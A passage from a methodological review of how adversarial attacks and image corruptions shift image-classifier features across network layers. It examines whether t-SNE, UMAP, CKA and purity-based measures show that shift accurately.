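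In Case A from the worked calculations, each copy was further from its original than the nearest clean point of another class was, so the score would be 0 in the feature space. It could still be close to 1 in the plot, where the affinities favour overlap. Checking for this difference would be easy, because the same formula works with feature vectors in place of dots.

The strangest result is for DENSER under the $L_\infty$ attack, where the score drops considerably at the fourth convolution, returns to nearly 1 a few layers later, and then falls to 0. The recovery could be real, because a layer can discard changes in some directions of the previous layer's features. A ReLU activation, for example, sets all negative values to zero, which erases any differences between them. But the recovery cannot have been complete. If an image and its perturbed copy had identical features at any layer, they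 would have identical features at every later layer, and the attack would have failed. Some difference too small to affect the score must have remained, and later layers amplified it.

The dip could also be an artefact. Each layer has its own t-SNE run, and the distance to the nearest image of another class changes from layer to layer. The score can fall because the copies moved further away, because images of other classes moved closer, or because t-SNE arranged the same neighbourhoods differently. Repeating the experiment on ten samples doesn't resolve this, because any two samples share about half their images and all ten use the same trained network. Valentim and colleagues also report that they tried to retrain the models and could not reproduce the results of the ready-made Wide ResNet.

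The score also does not rank the two networks by robustness. In the $L_2$ condition, it falls below 0.4 and stays there from the 23rd of 28 convolutions in the Wide ResNet, but only from the last convolution in DENSER. DENSER keeps clean and perturbed images together deeper into the network, yet the attack defeats both networks almost completely.

At DENSER's last convolution, the perturbed dots that do not overlap with their originals seem to encircle the clean ones. This resembles the halo that Case A might produce, but the plot alone can't confirm that the features moved as in Case A.

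### The same question in the full feature space

Two years earlier, in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) compared clean and adversarial images layer by layer, using similarity measures computed on all the features without an embedding. According to Valentim and colleagues' summary, similarity is typically high in the earlier layers and, in undefended networks, falls close to zero at the final layer. This supports the general shape of the t-SNE curve but is not evidence for the dip, which appeared in a single network under one type of attack.

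*Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) compares networks trained with ordinary labels, with a contrastive loss that uses labels, and with a contrastive loss that does not. In all three, clean and adversarial features differ markedly after standard training but are very similar after adversarial training, in which the network trains on attacked images. The paper also links greater similarity, especially near the end of the network, to greater robustness. One would expect similarity to matter most there, since only the last features reach the linear classifier.

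These results use CKA (centred kernel alignment), which compares how the points in each set are arranged relative to one another. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite and other geographic data, points out that CKA can therefore stay high even when individual points move substantially. CKA first subtracts the mean of each set, so it ignores any movement that all the copies share. In Case B, linear CKA between clean and perturbed features is exactly 1.

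A low CKA value is more informative than a high one, because if every copy stayed close to its original, the two arrangements would be nearly the same and CKA would be high. So the near-zero similarity that Cianfarani and colleagues found in the last layer of undefended networks is good evidence against pointwise invariance. The high similarity in adversarially trained networks is consistent with invariance but does not establish it.

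Results can also depend on the choice of similarity measure. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) re-examines an earlier finding, obtained with CKA, that different robust networks have similar features. Other measures agreed with CKA, so the finding is unlikely to be an artefact of that measure. But the comparison was between networks, and the measures may not agree when comparing clean and perturbed images within one network.

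### Classes that shatter

Ordinary corruption may affect features differently from deliberate adversarial attacks. The CIFAR-10-C experiment in *HOLE* tests one vision transformer, fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, under four corruptions at severities 1, 3 and 5. Each measurement uses 200 images, 20 per class, and averages over three samples. The features come from the last encoder layer.

The method links any two images whose features are closer than a threshold and counts the connected groups, or components. At a threshold of zero, each of the 200 images is its own component. As the threshold grows, components merge until one is left. The researchers then compare the components with the true classes in two ways. For components $C_k$, classes $T_j$ and $N$ images,

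$$P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \max_j |C_k \cap T_j|, \qquad H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \max_k |C_k \cap T_j|.$$

The global purity $P$ is the share of images that belong to the majority class of their component. $H$ is the share of images that lie in the largest piece of their class. When the classes are of equal size, $H$ equals what *HOLE* calls per-class purity.

| Severity | Corruption | Accuracy | Per-class purity | Global purity | Components |
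|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | 95.8% | 0.87 | 0.96 | 33 |
| 1 | Fog | 95.2% | 0.88 | 0.93 | 30 |
| 1 | Motion blur | 93.8% | 0.84 | 0.94 | 34 |
| 1 | JPEG compression | 89.2% | 0.73 | 0.95 | 57 |
| 1 | Gaussian noise | 88.7% | 0.69 | 0.96 | 58 |
| 3 | Fog | 92.2% | 0.83 | 0.92 | 34 |
| 3 | Motion blur | 85.7% | 0.62 | 0.95 | 76 |
| 3 | JPEG compression | 85.2% | 0.64 | 0.96 | 77 |
| 3 | Gaussian noise | 75.2% | 0.57 | 0.93 | 83 |
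| 5 | Motion blur | 81.8% | 0.52 | 0.95 | 94 |
| 5 | JPEG compression | 80.0% | 0.56 | 0.96 | 89 |
| 5 | Fog | 75.8% | 0.53 | 0.92 | 94 |
| 5 | Gaussian noise | 68.3% | 0.37 | 0.95 | 128 |

The researchers interpret this as shattering, in which a class breaks into many pieces, rather than mixing, in which different classes end up in the same piece. For example, if 20 cats and 20 dogs form ten groups of four, each with a single species, global purity is 1 and per-class purity is 0.2. If all forty form one group, global purity is 0.5 and per-class purity is 1. In the table, global purity hardly changes while per-class purity falls sharply, which looks like shattering.

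Small components are pure almost automatically. A component with one image is always pure, and *HOLE* proves that splitting a component can never lower global purity. In the clean network's first layer, for example, the 200 images form 199 components and purity rounds to 1.00, although the features have hardly begun to group by class.

Under the strongest Gaussian noise, the 200 images form 128 components, so at least 56 components must contain a single image. Every component adds at least one image to the majority count, so global purity could not have been lower than 128/200, or 0.64, even if the noise had mixed the classes thoroughly. Only 72 images could have counted against purity, and about 10 did. For clean images, about 8 of a possible 167 did. By this measure, mixing rises from about 5% to 14%, while global purity falls only from 0.96 to 0.95.

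The choice of threshold may also favour shattering. The clean values in the table match those *HOLE* reports elsewhere for the threshold that maximises $0.7P + 0.3H$, so this rule probably set the threshold here too. Under this rule, 200 single images score 0.715, more than the 0.65 for five components that each contain two complete classes. If corruption brings two classes close together, the rule therefore tends to select a shorter threshold, at which the classes are separate but in pieces. Clean images score 0.933, but images with the strongest noise score 0.776, not much above the score for no grouping.

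Other results in *HOLE* do show merging. In a separate test, salt-and-pepper noise set 10% of the pixels to extreme values, accuracy fell to 62%, and most classes soon merged into one component as the threshold grew. Under milder Gaussian noise, classes also merged at a shorter threshold than they did with clean images. A class can therefore both shatter and mix with others, because it lies in fragments at a short threshold, and at a longer one some fragments join those of another class before they join each other.

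Neither purity score measures how many images the network misclassifies. At severity 5 of Gaussian noise, about 10 of 200 images are in the minority of their component, but the network misclassifies about 63. A misclassified image that forms its own component counts as perfectly pure. The number of components is also hard to interpret by itself, because it mostly grows with sample size. A sample of 500 clean images had 138 components, more than 200 images had under the strongest noise. Ten clean samples of 200 images had between 18 and 52 components (at a somewhat different threshold setting), so the counts for mild fog and motion blur are within normal variation, while those for severe corruption are well outside it.

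Per-class purity follows accuracy more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.94 across the table's thirteen rows. The researchers call it an "accuracy-free indicator" of damage. Computing it requires the true labels but not the network's predictions, and anyone who has both can compute accuracy directly.

The experiment analyses each condition separately, so it measures how the images in one condition lie relative to each other. Because it does not compare each corrupted image with its original, it can't show how far the corrupted images have moved from the clean ones.

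### Neighbours of corrupted images

*Robust Generalized Category Discovery*, a single-author preprint (Wang, November 2026), puts clean and corrupted images into one feature space and is the source of the plot with filled and hollow markers. The task is to sort a pool of unlabelled images into "known" classes, which have labelled examples, and "novel" classes, which do not. In the experiment with the plot, the images come from CIFAR-100, with 80 known and 20 novel classes, and Gaussian noise at severity 5 degrades a quarter of the pool.

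The starting point is DINO, a vision transformer that learned its features without labels. With its weights unchanged, every corrupted novel-class image has another corrupted image as its nearest neighbour. If the noise had no effect on neighbourhoods, this would be true of about 25% of them. Wang states that two other counts for the same figure use the full feature space but doesn't say so for this one, though it would be odd to take this count from a plot.

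A result of 100% rules out distributional invariance. It also rules out the movement in Case A as the whole explanation, because there the nearest neighbours of each perturbed point were all clean. Corrupted images could become each other's neighbours because they share a large displacement, as in Case B, or because noise pushes all images into a small region of the feature space, whatever they show. Distances between the corrupted images would distinguish the two explanations, since only the second shrinks them.

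The corrupted images replace their originals in the pool, so no image appears in the plot in both clean and corrupted form. The neighbour count therefore cannot measure how far corruption moved an individual image's features.

Wang then compares an existing method, SimGCD, with the preprint's own, Robust-GCD, which estimates which corruption is present and trains on labelled images that it has corrupted in the same way. Robust-GCD assigns 39% of corrupted novel-class images to the cluster that holds most of the clean images of their class, while SimGCD assigns none. The preprint also reports a second measure, 57% for Robust-GCD and 8% for SimGCD, but defines it in two ways. In the text, it is the share of corrupted images whose nearest neighbour is a clean image of the same class. In the caption, it is the share whose nearest neighbour among the clean images has the same class.

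Under the first definition, at least 57% of corrupted images would have a clean image as their nearest neighbour, a large change from none in the original DINO features. Under the second, a corrupted image would count if the closest clean image belonged to its class, even if all its near neighbours were corrupted. The second definition seems more likely, because the figure shows the same measure for clean images as a reference line. On that reading, random matching among 20 equally common classes would score 5%, so SimGCD's 8% is hardly better than chance. Robust-GCD's 57% would be evidence that class information survives the noise, but not that clean and corrupted images mix.

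Agreement between the conditions can also improve while accuracy on some classes falls. When Wang added corrupted copies of labelled images to training, accuracy on corrupted images rose from 2.6% to 61.0% for known classes but fell from 8.2% to zero for novel classes. Wang suspects that the corrupted novel-class images were drawn towards the known classes. This would be a partial version of the cat-and-dog swap in a real network, and a plot coloured only by condition might show it as an improvement. Adding corrupted images from the novel classes, labelled with the model's most confident guesses, raised accuracy on corrupted images of those classes to 36.8%, still far below the 65.8% for clean ones.

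Robust-GCD also has a loss that pulls a corrupted copy towards its original if the cosine similarity of their features is below 0.5. Removing this loss had no consistent effect. With Gaussian noise, overall accuracy was 69.9% without it and 69.7% with it. Closeness between copies and originals may still matter. For two types of blur, Wang reports that almost every pair had passed the threshold by the end of training, so the loss had almost nothing left to correct.

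All these figures come from single training runs. The neighbour counts cover one dataset and one corruption at its highest severity, so they do not show at what severity the corrupted images begin to form a separate region.

### Following each image

*Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* directly measures how far corrupted features move from their clean counterparts. At each layer, it compares this distance with the average length of the clean feature vectors, giving a relative drift that can be compared across layers whose features have different scales. It also examines whether drift is still associated with prediction error after controlling for corruption severity.

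Controlling for severity matters because drift and error would both rise with it even if neither affected the other. The results in *HOLE* allow a rough check for per-class purity. At severity 1, the four corruptions have the same order by accuracy and by per-class purity. At severity 3, only motion blur and JPEG compression swap places. At severity 5, Gaussian noise is worst by both measures, but the order of the other three differs. Much of the association between accuracy and purity therefore remains at a fixed severity, although four corruptions are too few for a precise estimate.

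For each corrupted condition, *Beyond Accuracy* correlates the distance each image's features moved with the confidence of a linear classifier trained on clean features, and with whether the classifier is right. It also counts the images whose features moved further than the median and which the classifier still got wrong with confidence above 0.9. Large movement does the most harm in these cases because the classifier's confidence doesn't reveal the error. An embedding plot coloured by class and condition would not show which images these are.

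A distance between features can only be called large relative to some reference. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), a study of vision-language models, compares the distance between an image and its altered copy with the distance between that image and other randomly chosen images. Shifting, cropping or rescaling an image moves its features much less than this reference distance. Adding text on top of the image moves them by 0.177 on average, compared with 0.228 between random images, so the altered copy is on average more than three-quarters as far from its original as an unrelated image is. The paper notes that images from the same category would be a stricter reference and would make the movement look even larger.

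They also find that features can move this far while the model's answer stays the same. Their results for shifted images show the converse problem, in which accuracy stays stable even though predictions change. Of 27,944 answers, 694 switched between right and wrong in one direction and 618 in the other. Accuracy therefore changed by less than 0.3 percentage points, although nearly 5% of the answers switched.

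### Where the experiments agree and differ

The experiments all show that perturbations can substantially change the features near the output of networks without special training. The evidence is the t-SNE score and the layer-by-layer similarity measures for attacks, and the component and neighbour counts for corruption. The results differ on whether the classes mix. In the last layer of the networks that Valentim and colleagues attacked, perturbed images form clusters of mixed labels, whereas in *HOLE* most components of corrupted images contain a single class.

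The type of perturbation explains much of this difference, and its size explains less. An attack is designed to cause a wrong answer, whereas noise is random. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so changing each by up to 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of at most 1.74. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the level in one of the tests in *HOLE*, moves it about 5.5 if the noise is added at the original image size. Yet the vision transformer still classified 91.5% of the noisy images correctly, while the much smaller attacks left the two convolutional networks with almost no correct answers. Size does seem to matter within a single type of attack. The $L_\infty$ budget allows a change up to 3.5 times as large in Euclidean distance as the $L_2$ budget does, and the t-SNE score falls earlier under the $L_\infty$ attack.

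Results also depend on the layer. In the clean vision transformer of *HOLE*, 200 images form 159 components at encoder layer 9, 52 at layer 10 and 33 at layer 11, so classes at layer 9 are already fragmented before any corruption. Images of different classes are also close together in early layers and far apart in later ones, so the score of Valentim and colleagues compares a copy's movement with a different standard at each layer.

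The training also differs. Wang's DINO and the network in *HOLE* are vision transformers of the same size, but DINO learned without class labels, while the network in *HOLE* was fine-tuned on the ten classes used to test it. Fine-tuning might remove information about noise that is irrelevant to the classes. But SimGCD also fine-tunes on labelled images and still keeps the corrupted images in a separate region, so fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove that information.

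Architecture may account for more of the variation. In *HOLE*, the same salt-and-pepper noise left the vision transformer at 62% accuracy but reduced a ResNet-50 to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. The ResNet-50's clusters also collapsed almost completely. The two networks also differed in pretraining and in their accuracy on clean images (96.0% and 89.5%), so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture.

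## How plot settings and readers change the conclusion

A researcher plotting several perturbation severities has to decide which feature vectors share a layout, which perplexity to use and where the points start. Each choice can change the plot even though the feature vectors stay the same.

### Which conditions share a layout

Many papers run t-SNE once per condition and print the panels side by side. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024) point out in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* that the t-SNE cost stays the same when the whole layout is rotated or shifted. The panels therefore have no common coordinates, and readers cannot compare a dot's position in the clean panel with its position in the panel for severity 5.

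A researcher could rotate and shift the second panel to fit the first as closely as possible, then measure the remaining distance between paired dots. But the fitting removes any movement that all the copies share, and the remaining distance includes both real changes and differences between runs.

A joint fit gives all the points common coordinates, but each condition can then alter the placement of the others. In Case B from the worked calculations, severe corruption (severity 5) moves every copy by the same vector $v$, with squared length 500. When these points were fitted with the clean points alone, they had 99.3% of their affinity with one another, which favours separate islands. Suppose the fit also includes four milder severities that move the copies by $v/5$, $2v/5$, $3v/5$ and $4v/5$. At perplexity 30, a point at severity 5 then has only 41% of its affinity with other points at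 severity 5 and 56% with points at severity 4, including 40% with its own copy there. Each severity is linked to the next in this way, so the islands can join into a continuous band from clean to severity 5, although the clean and severity-5 vectors have not changed.

Another option is to fit the map on clean images, freeze it and add the perturbed images one at a time. Standard t-SNE has no formula for placing new points, but Liu and colleagues define one, which they call the LOO-map (for "leave one out"). It places a new feature vector $x$ at the position $y$ that minimises

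$$L(y; x) = -2\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i(x) \log w(y_i, y) + \log S(y), \qquad w(a,b) = \frac{1}{1 + \lVert a - b\rVert^2}.$$

Here $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the frozen clean dots, $v_i(x)$ is the affinity between $x$ and clean point $i$, and $S(y)$ is the sum of $w$ over all pairs of dots, including the new one. The first term pulls the new dot towards its neighbours, and the second keeps it from getting too close to other dots.

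With a frozen map, perturbed images cannot disturb the clean layout, and a line can join each perturbed dot to its original. But perturbed images also cannot attract one another, so a group that is separate in the feature space cannot form its own island. Freezing the map also makes overlap more likely. If a perturbation adds a vector $u$ at right angles to all differences between clean points, it adds the same constant, $\lVert u \rVert^2$, to every squared distance from the new point, and this constant cancels in the new point's affinities, as it does for the impostor datasets. (The clean points' affinities for the new point shrink, but this mostly weakens the pull without redirecting it.) The map therefore draws the copy towards the same clean neighbours, however far it has moved in the feature space. In Case B, a frozen map would tend to show overlap where a joint fit of the same two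 conditions would tend to show islands. Overlap in a frozen map is therefore weak evidence of invariance, whereas a large displacement more often means that an image's neighbours among the clean images have changed.

A researcher can also link successive maps by starting the run for each severity from the finished layout of the previous one. This keeps the orientation and usually the arrangement of the clusters. A stronger link adds a penalty such as

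$$\lambda \sum_i \lVert y_i^{(s)} - y_i^{(s-1)} \rVert^2$$

to the cost at severity $s$. The sequence becomes easier to follow, but some of its stability comes from the method. With a large enough $\lambda$, the dots hardly move whatever happens to the features. And if each map contains only one severity, a movement shared by all copies remains invisible.

### Perplexity and starting positions

Liu and colleagues show the effect of perplexity by applying t-SNE to 500 points from two overlapping Gaussian distributions in a plane, which are already two-dimensional and need no reduction. At perplexity 5, t-SNE breaks them into many small fragments. At perplexity 50, it produces two well-separated clusters and places the points from the region of overlap at the cluster edges. Neither plot shows that the groups overlap. A robustness researcher could mistake the fragments for classes that have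 split up under corruption, or the gap for proof that the classes are still easy to separate.

The best perplexity also varies between datasets. In *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), 20 graduate students compared t-SNE plots of eight datasets at perplexities of 5, 15, 30, 40 and 50. The students knew the number and sizes of the classes and chose the plot that seemed to show the cluster structure most accurately. The majority chose a perplexity of 5 for three datasets, 15 for two and 40 for three.

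Automatic rules for choosing the perplexity can also disagree. For one dataset on mouse brain cells, Liu and colleagues report that four diagnostic methods gave recommended perplexities of 10, 95 or 145, and one gave both 10 and 145, depending on the criterion. When plots compare corruption severities, using one perplexity for all panels may suit the clean features better than the corrupted ones, but choosing it separately for each panel introduces a difference unrelated to the network.

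Jeon and colleagues summarise two widely cited guides in their review of visual analytics. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (2016), Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson showed that t-SNE's settings can greatly distort how classes lie relative to one another, including how separate they look. Kobak and Linderman (2021) found that the starting positions strongly affect how faithful t-SNE and UMAP plots are, and recommended starting from a PCA layout. A PCA start makes runs easier to reproduce, but it does not restore the distances that t-SNE's affinities discard.

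### Adding or removing a few points

To measure how much one extra image changes a t-SNE plot, Liu and colleagues compared the layout $Y$ of $n$ points with the layout $\tilde Y$ of the same points after adding one more. Their measure is the relative change

$$\epsilon_n = \frac{\lVert Y - \tilde Y \rVert_F}{\lVert Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared coordinates. For features of CIFAR-10 images, the average change was 4.2% with 1,000 points and 3.9% with 5,000.

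Liu and colleagues found that one extra image had a small effect, whereas in the example of Bergam and colleagues, one inserted point made two clusters disappear. But Bergam and colleagues put that point in the worst possible position, the empty middle of the data. Liu and colleagues also started the second run from the finished first layout, so they measured how stable one solution is, not how much two independent runs differ. A small effect from one extra image also doesn't imply a small effect from 10,000 perturbed copies.

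In examples from Draganov and Dohn, adding a few points to a dataset changed its UMAP plot significantly. The data lay on a "swiss roll", a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions. They added 10 and then 20 points directly on the sheet, so its shape did not change. Plots made with PCA and with Isomap (which measures distances along a graph of neighbours) stayed the same. Repeated runs on the unchanged roll would help show whether the added points caused the variation, because UMAP's random sampling can also alter the layout.

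A UMAP plot can also fail to show a real change. Draganov and Dohn compared a flat sheet of points with two altered versions. One added a line of points perpendicular to the sheet, and the other added heavy-tailed noise in the third dimension, which put a few points very far from the sheet. PCA and Isomap showed both changes, but the UMAP plots stayed much the same. The noisy sheet is the closer parallel to image corruption. A perturbation that scatters feature vectors in a direction in which the clean data hardly vary could leave a UMAP plot looking as tidy as before.

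Resampling can reveal some of this instability. DynamicViz, one of the methods Liu and colleagues tested, runs the embedding on many random resamples of the data and measures how much each dot's distances to its neighbours vary. Robustness researchers could do the same with several seeds and subsets of images. If the runs agreed, the pattern would not be an accident of one seed, but the plot could still be unfaithful, because errors caused by t-SNE's affinities recur in every run.

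### Checking false and missing neighbours

Two standard scores, trustworthiness and continuity, compare neighbourhoods in the plot with those in the feature space. Let $r(i,j)$ be the rank of point $j$ by distance from point $i$ in the feature space, with the nearest point ranked 1, and let $\hat r(i,j)$ be its rank in the plot. For a chosen number of neighbours $k$, let $U_k(i)$ contain the points that are among the $k$ nearest to $i$ in the plot but not in the feature space, and let $V_k(i)$ contain those for which the reverse holds. Then

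$$T(k) = 1 - \frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j \in U_k(i)} \big(r(i,j) - k\big),$$

$$C(k) = 1 - \frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j \in V_k(i)} \big(\hat r(i,j) - k\big).$$

Trustworthiness $T$ falls when the plot contains false neighbours, and continuity $C$ falls when the plot separates true ones. For $k$ below $n/2$, both lie between 0 and 1, and 1 is best.

Trustworthiness is the more useful score for a claim of overlap. If a plot of Case A, in which every copy moves far in its own direction, mixed the clean and perturbed points of each class evenly, $T$ would be about 0.68 with $k = 30$. That should make a researcher suspicious, especially since a random arrangement of the 200 points would score about 0.53. Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, criticise such scores as hard to interpret for a single plot. They also ask whether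 $k$ should match the perplexity, since the score depends on $k$.

Both scores use only ranks, so they miss errors in distance and are identical for strongly clustered data and their weakly clustered impostor. Averaging over all points can also hide a serious error in a few. If one remote outlier lands inside a cluster and becomes a false neighbour of about $k$ dots, $T$ falls by only about $1/n$, or 0.0001 for 10,000 images.

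Van der Hoorn and colleagues try to locate the source of an error by separating two phases. The first turns feature vectors into affinities, and the second turns affinities into positions. They evaluate the first phase by giving each point a precision,

$$\mathcal{P}_i = \frac{\sum_{j:\, \ell_j = \ell_i} \omega_{ij}}{\sum_j \omega_{ij}},$$

where $\omega_{ij}$ is the affinity and $\ell_i$ the label of point $i$. A second measure, recall, is the share of the points with the same label to which point $i$ is connected. It is needed because precision favours small neighbourhoods, which can break clusters into pieces.

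They use class labels, but the same formula works with the condition as the label. The precision of a perturbed point would then be close to 0 in Case A and about 0.99 in Case B. If the conditions overlapped in a joint plot of Case A, this check would show that the overlap came from the affinities and not from an unlucky layout. It would not measure how far the copies had moved.

### Jumps between clusters

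Liu and colleagues also examined how a dot moves when its feature vector changes gradually. They took two overlapping Gaussian clusters and moved an extra point in a straight line from one centre to the other. Between 47% and 48% of the way, its dot jumped from one cluster in the plot to the other.

They explain the jump with a theorem about two equally large clusters that lie far apart in the plot, centred at $\theta$ and $-\theta$. The new point has almost the same affinity with both, but slightly more, by an amount $\varepsilon$, with every point in the first. Near the midpoint, the force on its dot is approximately

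$$\frac{y_\parallel - y_\perp + \varepsilon\theta}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2},$$

where $y_\parallel$ is the part of the dot's position along the line between the clusters and $y_\perp$ the part at right angles to it. The first part pushes the dot outwards along the line, away from the midpoint, so it cannot rest there. A tiny $\varepsilon$ decides which cluster it joins.

If rising severity moves an image's feature vector steadily from the cats towards the dogs, a frozen map might still show its dot among the cats up to severity 3 and then among the dogs at severity 4. The features would appear invariant for three levels and then suddenly fail, although they had been moving all along.

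To find dots close to such a jump, Liu and colleagues define a perturbation score,

$$\max_{e \in \{\pm e_1, \pm e_2, \pm e_3\}} \lVert f_i(x_i + \lambda e) - y_i \rVert,$$

where $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ are the first three principal directions of the data, $\lambda$ is a step length chosen by the user, and $f_i$ is the LOO-map with every dot frozen except dot $i$. A high score means that a moderate change in the feature vector would send the dot far away.

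One test used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and ran t-SNE jointly on its features for CIFAR-10 test images and photographs of textures, which belong to none of the ten classes. Some textures ended up inside the compact clusters for deer, trucks and automobiles. In the feature space, these textures resembled both CIFAR-10 images and other textures, so the plot made their membership in those clusters look much more certain than it was. A plot coloured by dataset would have shown partial overlap between the two datasets.

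For these three clusters, the perturbation score separated the misplaced textures from the CIFAR-10 images with an average AUROC of 0.75, meaning that a randomly chosen texture scored higher than a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 image 75% of the time. Chance is 50%, so the score is useful as a warning but too weak to sort individual images reliably. Two other detection methods had AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.41.

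The perturbation score measures what would happen to a dot after a hypothetical step in one of six directions. A real corruption may move the features in another direction, so a low score does not show that they stayed in place. In Case A, a copy could have moved far at right angles to the clean data and still be well inside a cluster. The exact calculation is also slow. It takes about 35 seconds per point on a laptop, or two days for 5,000 points. Liu and colleagues reduce the 35 seconds to about half a second by using approximations and preselecting dots near cluster edges.

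Their second diagnostic, the singularity score, detects the small false fragments that appear at low perplexity. The score for dot $i$ is $1/\lambda_{\min}(H_i)$, where $H_i$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the t-SNE cost with respect to the dot's position, and $\lambda_{\min}$ is its smallest eigenvalue. A small eigenvalue means that the cost is nearly flat in some direction, so a tiny change in the input can move the dot a long way. When the perplexity is too low, high scores appear at random places across the plot. As the perplexity rises, the highest scores fall quickly and then level off, and Liu and colleagues recommend a perplexity near the point where they start to level off. This helps avoid false fragments but does not stop t-SNE from exaggerating the gaps between whole clusters.

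### Can readers recognise a poor classifier?

Readers can draw the wrong conclusion even from a carefully made plot. Draganov and Dohn tested this informally with a VGG11 network, a standard convolutional classifier, trained on MNIST digits. They plotted the features of its last convolutional layer at four stages of training, with a UMAP and a t-SNE plot in a separate column for each stage. The network's accuracy was 72% at one stage and above 90% at the other three. They asked "various coworkers" which column was the bad one, and about half answered correctly.

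A person guessing among four columns would be right 25% of the time, so half of the readers being right is better than chance if enough people took part. Draganov and Dohn do not say how many did. If everyone guessed, at least half would be right 26% of the time in a group of four, but 1.4% of the time in a group of twenty. The plots may therefore have contained some information about accuracy, but about half the readers missed a gap of at least 18 percentage points.

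The plots may have represented the features accurately even though readers made mistakes. Midway through training, the features may already separate the digits well while the final layers have not yet learned to use them. A plot could then correctly show separate classes for a network that often gives the wrong answer. Either way, a reader who infers accuracy from separation will be misled. The test used no perturbed images, so it does not show how well readers judge robustness.

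### Which tasks suit which plots

Xia and colleagues ran a much larger and more controlled study, with 60 participants, 12 reduction methods and eight datasets. The datasets had between 151 and 1,083 points in three to eight classes. All points were grey unless a task required one point or cluster in red. In each of four tasks, participants drew a loop around the points they wanted to select for every combination of method and dataset.

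Precision here is the share of selected points that belong to the correct class, and recall is the share of that class that the participant selected.

| Task | Highest precision | Average precision, all methods | Average recall, all methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select all clusters | 89% (UMAP) | 69% | 67% |
| Select the cluster a marked point belongs to | 86% (UMAP) | 67% | 74% |
| Select the cluster nearest to a marked one | 44% (UMAP) | 32% | 60% |
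| Select the densest cluster | 41% (t-SNLE, a linear variant of t-SNE) | 29% | 46% |

t-SNE came second to UMAP in precision on the first two tasks, with 85% on both. These results support using either method to find clusters that exist, but the design favoured success. Xia and colleagues selected datasets whose classes at least one method could separate visibly, and they used the perplexities that the 20 students had picked with knowledge of the classes. No dataset lacked clusters, so the study cannot show how often readers see clusters that are not there.

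The distance task matters more for robustness plots, because concluding that the perturbed cats have stayed closer to the clean cats than to the dogs means comparing distances between clusters. Someone who picked one of the other classes at random would have found the nearest about 28% of the time, so an average precision of 32% is barely better than guessing. The results are mixed on whether methods such as PCA, which try to preserve large distances, make the task more accurate. PCA had higher recall than UMAP (74% against 54%) but significantly lower precision (39% against 44%), and Xia and colleagues rejected their own hypothesis that such methods would do better. Jeon and colleagues nonetheless cite this study as evidence that such methods improve accuracy.

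### A preference for clear clusters

Finally, the participants ranked all 12 plots of each dataset by how well they thought the clusters were separated. The top plot earned 12 points and the bottom plot 1. UMAP averaged 9.3 and t-SNE 8.6, compared with 5.9 for PCA and 4.5 for NMF, another linear method, which came last. Yet NMF had the highest recall in the distance task and almost the same precision as UMAP. The plots readers preferred were therefore good for finding clusters, but not always for comparing the distances between them.

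Jeon and colleagues found a similar preference among researchers, some of whom justified their choice of method by saying it produces visually distinct clusters. They also cite two studies, by Morariu and colleagues and by Doh and colleagues, that identify clear separation as a main reason people prefer one plot to another. Some of the 12 practitioners Jeon and colleagues interviewed regarded t-SNE and UMAP as "immune to criticism".

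This preference can bias the selection of evidence. With five perplexities and ten seeds, a researcher has 50 plots of the same features to choose from. If they print the one with the clearest clusters, the clusters look clear partly because the researcher picked that plot. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) describes a related pattern in 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. Researchers often use a plot first to confirm structure they already expect, which reassures them about the data and the method, and then use the same plot to generate new hypotheses. Cashman and colleagues warn that this can lead to spurious interpretations. In a robustness paper, the expected structure is usually a set of separate classes, so people may trust a plot that shows this separation more than they should.

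### Do t-SNE plots reveal outliers?

A perturbation that ruins the features of only a few images would turn them into outliers, which a t-SNE plot may not reveal. Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE cannot show a single point as extremely far from the others, no matter how far away it is in the feature space. Jeon and colleagues, however, consider both t-SNE and UMAP well suited to identifying outliers, and cite Xia and colleagues as empirical support.

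Most of this conflict disappears because the user study did not ask participants to spot outliers. The evidence comes from the second task, in which participants saw a marked point and selected the cluster it belonged to. Xia and colleagues chose difficult points, those with the lowest silhouette score in the original data, which lie near the boundary of their class. The correct answer was always one of the classes. A method that pulls stray points into the nearest cluster can do well on this task for the same reason that it hides outliers.

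The theorem still allows a gap of about three times the diameter of the remaining dots, which any reader would notice, so it does not by itself make t-SNE useless for finding outliers. The stronger evidence against t-SNE comes from the experiments of Bergam and colleagues, where the gaps were usually far smaller. To test this directly, researchers could plant points at known distances from the clusters and record how often readers find them. Until someone does, a t-SNE plot without visible outliers is poor evidence that no image's features moved far.

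## Testing invariance in the full feature space

Researchers can test all four kinds of invariance on the feature vectors, without a plot. For $n$ images, let $z_i$ be the feature vector of clean image $i$ and $z_i'$ the feature vector of its perturbed copy.

| Invariance | Test | Baseline | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | distance within each clean-perturbed pair | distance between clean images of one class | takes no account of direction |
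| Distributional | neighbour shares, maximum mean discrepancy, condition classifier | two separate sets of clean images | passes when classes swap places |
| Class-conditional | the same three tests within each class | two separate sets of clean images from that class | needs many images per class |
| Prediction | accuracy and agreement of predictions | clean accuracy | agreement is perfect for a constant classifier |

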